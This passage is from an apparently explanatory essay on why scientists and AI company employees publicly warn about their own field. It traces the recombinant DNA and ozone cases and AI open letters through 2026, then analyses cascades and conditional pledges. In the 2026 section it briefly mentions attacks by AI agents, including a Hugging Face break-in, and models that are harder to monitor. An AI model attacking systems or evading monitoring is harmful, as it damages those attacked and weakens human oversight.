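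None of these studies measured whether people spoke up. The Harvard audience answered an anonymous poll, Hoes and Gilardi asked people how concerned they were, and the climate experiments measured only support for public action. An expert survey could change what people say in public without changing their private concern, as the election news did in Pittsburgh.

Surveys of expert risk estimates may affect the researchers themselves. Grace's main defence of asking for such uncertain guesses is that people often assumed nobody working in AI was worried, and the surveys showed this to be false. If researchers shared that assumption, the results should have made some of them readier to talk. If they already knew some colleagues were worried, the results would have given them something to cite but wouldn't have revealed new allies. It isn't clear which is true, because the surveys measure what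 researchers think, not what they believe their colleagues think.

The Delphi study lists well over a hundred of its experts as authors but keeps their ratings anonymous. The paper gives most of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but readers cannot tell which experts are alarmed. Taking part is therefore safer for an expert than signing a warning, but it is also a weaker commitment.

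Newspapers seem to prefer a named person's risk estimate to a survey's. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) took the figure in its headline from one person, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in the same month that AI Impacts published a survey in which about 760 researchers put the risk at 10% or more.

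## When do scientists and engineers warn publicly about their own field?

Hubinger's estimate was newsworthy partly because he had attached his name and his job to it. A public warning from an insider is direct evidence of voiced concern, since employers, funders and rivals can all see who gave it. Biologists in the 1970s and atmospheric chemists a little later gave such warnings, and enough is known about both cases to trace how they came to speak publicly.

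### Recombinant DNA

In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described a planned experiment to colleagues on a course at Cold Spring Harbor. Berg wanted to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who was teaching the course, phoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed at first, but he then asked other scientists, found that nobody could rule out the danger, and put off the experiment.

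For two years the worry stayed mostly among specialists. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a research conference in New Hampshire that he and Stanley Cohen had found a fairly simple way to join DNA from different sources and grow it in bacteria. Some listeners asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. A large majority then voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, but the vote to make the letter public passed by only 48 to 42. Evidently, many attendees were willing to share their worry with the Academy but not with the public.

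The Academy asked Berg to form a committee, and in July 1974 he and ten others published what became known as the Berg letter. In it, they asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment, one involving antibiotic resistance and toxins and the other involving tumour viruses. They admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The signers included Cohen and Boyer, the two people with the most to gain from the technique.

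About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Most agreed to replace the moratorium with safety precautions that grew stricter as the possible danger rose. A few kept objecting until the end of the meeting, including James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter but now wanted the restrictions lifted.

Boyer's talk, which set this off, was a demonstration of a capability rather than a report of an accident. It moved people quickly, but some in the audience had been thinking about the hazards since Pollack's call. Each step also left the people taking the next one less isolated. Pollack had to persuade one man on the telephone, while the committee could cite a vote and a request from the Academy.

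### The ozone layer

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper on CFCs, the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

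A chlorine atom is not used up when it destroys ozone, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Rowland told his wife that the work was going well but might mean the end of the world.

The paper got little attention until September, when Rowland and Molina called for a ban on CFCs at a meeting of the American Chemical Society. Manufacturers disputed the theory. By Rowland's account, industry groups and many chemistry departments largely stopped inviting him to speak for about a decade, the kind of professional loss that makes other people wait to speak out.

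The Academy's 1976 report supported the theory but advised waiting up to two years before regulating. American officials announced plans to restrict CFCs the next month, and by the end of 1978 the United States had banned them in most spray cans. Grace compares this to someone who smells smoke, looks for the fire, and comes back to tell friends, some of whom then worry too.

Concern then faded, partly because estimates of the damage fell. In 1979 the Academy expected CFCs to destroy about 16% of the ozone layer eventually, but by 1984 it expected less than 5%. In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third since the mid-1970s, a drop that no model had predicted.

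Farman's group had noticed low readings several years earlier. They doubted their old instrument, partly because NASA, which had a satellite measuring ozone worldwide, had reported nothing wrong. NASA's software had flagged the satellite's lowest readings as probable errors. Farman was reassured by NASA's silence, much as the students in the smoke-filled room were by one another's, but unlike them he eventually checked whether his readings were right.

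The Antarctic ozone hole comes closer to a fire alarm than anything in the DNA case. But countries had already signed a framework treaty on ozone two months before Farman published, and they agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down the hole's part in the agreement for that reason. The hole probably made governments act faster and go further than they otherwise would have. They could act within two and a half years of Farman's paper because people had spent the previous eleven years developing the theory, taking measurements and setting up diplomatic negotiations.

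### Open letters and statements about AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter, excerpted on Longterm Wiki, argued that decisions about such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Some signatures on the first published list were fake, which gave critics an easy way to dismiss the letter.

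Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, did not sign. He was working for Google, and he later told the *New York Times* that he had not wanted to criticise the company or its rivals until he left. He resigned that May and began warning publicly. An observer could not have inferred from his silence in March how worried he was.

A few weeks later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its organisers said they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took such risks seriously. This time Hinton signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

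| Statement | What it asked for | Insiders who signed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A six-month pause in training the most powerful systems | Some academics and executives, but few senior people at the leading companies |
| May 2023 | Making extinction risk a global priority | Hinton and the heads of three leading companies |
| June 2024 | Protection for employees who warn the public | 13 current and former employees, six of them anonymous |
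| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Hinton and other prominent researchers, but few current employees |
| July 2026 | Government support for tools to slow AI development | 1,134 employees at launch, 267 of them anonymous |

Many insiders signed statements that required little of their employers. The 2025 list doesn't show whether insiders who didn't sign disagreed with a ban or agreed with it but feared for their jobs.

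The June 2024 letter was about that fear. Its signers wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", according to The Hill. Eleven of the thirteen had worked or still worked at OpenAI, the New York Post (2024) reported, and everyone still there signed anonymously. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who organised the letter, had refused to sign such an agreement. For someone in his position, *c* was a known sum, the value of shares that he said made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later told former staff that it would not take their shares away.

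The signers wanted protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to report concerns to regulators and the public. Anonymous reports would help officials learn of a danger, but they do little to show a worried colleague that others share her concern.

### The summer of 2026

Another employee letter, from early 2026, was more explicit about the importance of knowing that others shared the signers' concerns. In it, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees opposed government pressure over military uses of AI and said this pressure relied on dividing the companies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their argument that the strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

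The larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then move faster than people's ability to control the results. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the letter did not ask for a stop or a pause.

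A copy of the list on the code-sharing site GitHub has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). They included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. About 24% signed anonymously, compared with 46% of the much smaller group in June 2024.

Signing the letter was probably safe for most of them. OpenAI endorsed its aim in a company statement, which thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee doesn't need much courage to sign a letter that her chief executive has signed or helped write. Yet 267 people hid their names, so some must have thought that signing carried a risk.

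Jacob Coxon took a much larger risk six weeks later. He was 27 and had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September he announced his resignation on X, accusing both companies of racing towards superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of his statement, including his claim that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately". If he was right, they were falsifying their preferences in the way Kuran describes.

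Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he was also criticising. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he at first decided only to leave, then concluded that the resignation itself could be useful.

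Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that three Anthropic colleagues soon backed Coxon in public. Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate", and Samuel Marks also supported it. Hubinger estimated the risk at more than 10%, but said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about later ones that could improve themselves.

In July, Amodei signed a request for the means to slow down. On 12 September, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* reports that Altman and Elon Musk supported him the same day (Day, 2026). Demis Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*.

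### Did they follow one another?

The dates alone look like a cascade, but they can't rule out separate reactions to the same news. In a cascade, the letter would have made the subject respectable, which led a researcher to resign, his colleagues to agree with him, and the heads of four AI companies to say something similar within days. The same sequence could occur if all these people were responding to the same news at different speeds.

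| Date in 2026 | Who spoke | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 1,134 employees | AI may soon automate AI research, and no company can slow down alone |
| 4 September | State lawmakers | AI systems' recent behaviour was a "warning shot" |
| 8 September | Coxon | The race between companies, and models that are harder to monitor |
| Soon afterwards | Hubinger, Marks and Benton | Coxon was right |
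| 12 September | Amodei | Faster progress since about the summer, and attacks by AI agents |
| 12 September onwards | Altman, Musk and Hassabis | Amodei was right, broadly |

The lawmakers had led the campaigns for three state laws on AI safety. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on AI companies to coordinate the pace of development. They did so before Coxon spoke, so Coxon's resignation did not give them the idea.

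Many of the people in the table also gave overlapping reasons. Coxon said that "warning shots like the Hugging Face attack" had made agreements between companies more achievable. According to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, Amodei also cited attacks by OpenAI's agents. He wrote that he had changed his mind "over the last few months". Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". Unless these accounts are rationalisations, Amodei and Altman were moving towards this position before Coxon resigned.

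The break-in may not have prompted the July letter, though. The organisers had probably begun before OpenAI's disclosure, because it would have been hard to agree a text, consult a company and collect more than a thousand signatures in the week after it. Only one of the signers' 70 comments mentions the break-in by name, while many more are about speed. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that a year earlier he had still written his own code, but now he gave Claude instructions and it ran his experiments. People whose jobs had changed like this shared a reason for concern that did not depend on any single event.

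Nor does Coxon's timing show that the letter moved him. Lichtenberg counts at least five notable departures or mass statements since Hinton left Google in May 2023, or about one every eight months. If they came at random at that rate, another would follow within six weeks of any given one about

1 − e^(−1.4/8) ≈ 16%

of the time. Coxon had signed the letter himself, so he may simply have been worried in July and more worried in September.

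The links between statements are clearest over a few days. Hubinger, Marks and Benton were responding to Coxon, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis were responding to Amodei. They may all have held these views for months, but another person's statement gave them an occasion to express them. Coxon's resignation might also have affected when Amodei published his essay or how bluntly he wrote it. Drafts from before 8 September would help show whether it did.

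Shared news and experience probably account for most of the worry, but one person's statement often determined when the next person spoke. What they were willing to say also changed. In July the signers wanted an option to slow down if necessary. By mid-September one chief executive wrote that companies must slow down, and others agreed with him.

The signature count provides little evidence of a public cascade. Willison recorded 1,324 names by 2 August, so about 86% of those signers had already joined when the list went public. If people had signed mainly because they saw others' names, more of them should have joined after publication. Some may have signed earlier because colleagues told them who else was on the list, but the published count doesn't measure this.

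Several signers hoped the list would make coordination easier. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people in both countries and at all the companies could see that the others wanted to slow down.

Attention to Coxon's post was a different kind of cascade. More than 100 million people or automated accounts had viewed it within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike when he left OpenAI in 2024. Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million views in two days. Lichtenberg suggests that opposition to data centres had made the public more willing to listen by September, and that a chance burst of early attention may account for the rest of the difference.

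The messages also differed more than he acknowledges. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma's letter was so vague that Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* mocked it. Coxon said that the people building AI thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and a senior colleague publicly agreed. Coxon's warning is easier to repeat and would probably have spread further than the others whatever month it came out.

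### Pledges that depend on other people

The organisers of an open letter can protect signers by publishing all the names at once. A conditional pledge protects them further, because each person promises to act only if enough others make the same promise. If too few do, no one has to act and the offers can stay private. Crowdfunding sites often work this way, returning the money if a project misses its target.

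In the speaking game, a researcher's expected gain from speaking was *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, where the second term is her expected loss from speaking alone. If she pledges to speak only if her colleague does too, her expected gain becomes *pb*, which is positive if she thinks there is any chance he will agree. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, she needed a 75% chance that he would join her before speaking was worthwhile, but a 1% chance is enough to justify signing the pledge.

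The ten worried engineers, whose thresholds ran from 1 to 9, could use the same method. Each would tell a trusted organiser, in confidence, how many others they need alongside them before going public. The organiser would find the largest group in which everyone's condition is met, which here is all ten, and publish their names together. All ten would then have gone public without any of them becoming braver or more worried. If the two most reluctant had each insisted on 12 colleagues, the organiser could still have published the other eight names.

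The method removes the fear of being alone but not the temptation to let others act instead, which seems to have kept some of the Hong Kong students at home. Requiring every member of a group to join deals with that temptation, because everyone is then needed, but it lets one person block the rest. The organiser also holds a list of employees who have admitted to being worried, and a leak would expose them alone.

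People may also break the promise. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, invites readers to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people make the same pledge. Among the Hong Kong students, 17% said they would take part and 3% did. At that rate, 100,000 pledges would produce about 18,000 marchers. People who seek out a pledge are probably more committed than students answering a survey, but many of them would have to travel a long way.

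Companies could make conditional pledges too. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, asking Hassabis to say publicly that the company would stop developing more powerful models if its main rivals agreed to stop. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a more detailed arrangement in which a company pauses some of its work when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities, and the other companies then pause theirs. It cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts thought a company should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous abilities.

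The Montreal Protocol shows that governments will accept such a condition. It could not take effect until at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's CFC consumption, had ratified it. A government could therefore commit itself without fear of restricting its own industry while most of the world kept using CFCs.

A conditional pledge is worth little if the person making it decides whether the condition has been met. In the mid-1970s DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. In 1988 it announced that it would stop.

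The July 2026 signers said that each company was under pressure not to slow down alone, which implies that some would slow down together, but none promised to. In September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators lasting access to its work, a step Amodei could take even if no other company did. Altman then said OpenAI would do the same. Neither company said how much it would slow down if the other did.

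### Reasons to discount a warning

Some critics think Anthropic called for a slowdown because new rules would protect its position and hinder smaller competitors, TheWrap reports. Talk of extinction can also work as advertising, because it implies that the product is powerful. Companies' actions often conflict with their leaders' warnings. For example, Musk signed the call for a six-month pause in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

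These are good reasons to be careful with statements from chief executives, though a warning can be both self-serving and correct. DuPont began to support international limits on CFCs in 1986, when it was well placed to sell the substitutes, and the ozone layer was in fact thinning. The commercial explanation fits Coxon poorly. As a commentary in Fortune (2026) noted, giving up his shares protected him from the charge that he stood to make millions. He did gain fame, which some people want more than money, but he had little reason to expect it after Sharma's letter drew so little attention.

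Selection bias is harder to rule out, because a list of signatures leaves out everyone who read the letter and disagreed with it. Nearly half the July signers worked at Anthropic, which was founded by people who had left OpenAI over safety and attracts staff with similar worries. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, describes AI safety as a tightly connected set of communities with its own forums, careers advice and funders. She argues that the press has treated a few prominent companies and people as speaking for far more people than they represent.

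If many signers learned their views from the same people, 1,134 names are much weaker evidence than 1,134 separate judgements would be. Ahmed wrote before any of the employee letters, and the July list does include recruiters, network engineers and salespeople as well as safety researchers. Concern, or at least willingness to sign, had therefore spread beyond the specialists, though the new signers may not have examined the danger for themselves.

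The signers didn't all agree with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option of slowing down later. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement". Because the wording let all three sign, a name alone doesn't show which of these views a person holds.

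A costly warning avoids much of this, but it mainly proves sincerity. Suppose 5,000 people do this kind of work, and each year one in a thousand would become frightened enough to resign even if the technology were safe. About five people a year would then sincerely give up their jobs and shares over a danger that did not exist. An outsider should therefore give less weight to any one resignation than to whether there are more of them than usual, and whether the people leaving had previously seemed unworried. Coxon's case is interesting on the second point because he had spent three years making models more capable, not studying their dangers.

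At the other extreme, the thousandth employee to sign *Pacing the Frontier* risked little, and in some offices a colleague might have asked why her name was missing if she hadn't signed. The July signers could also carry on with their work as before, whereas the eleven people who signed the Berg letter had promised to put off experiments that some of them badly wanted to do.
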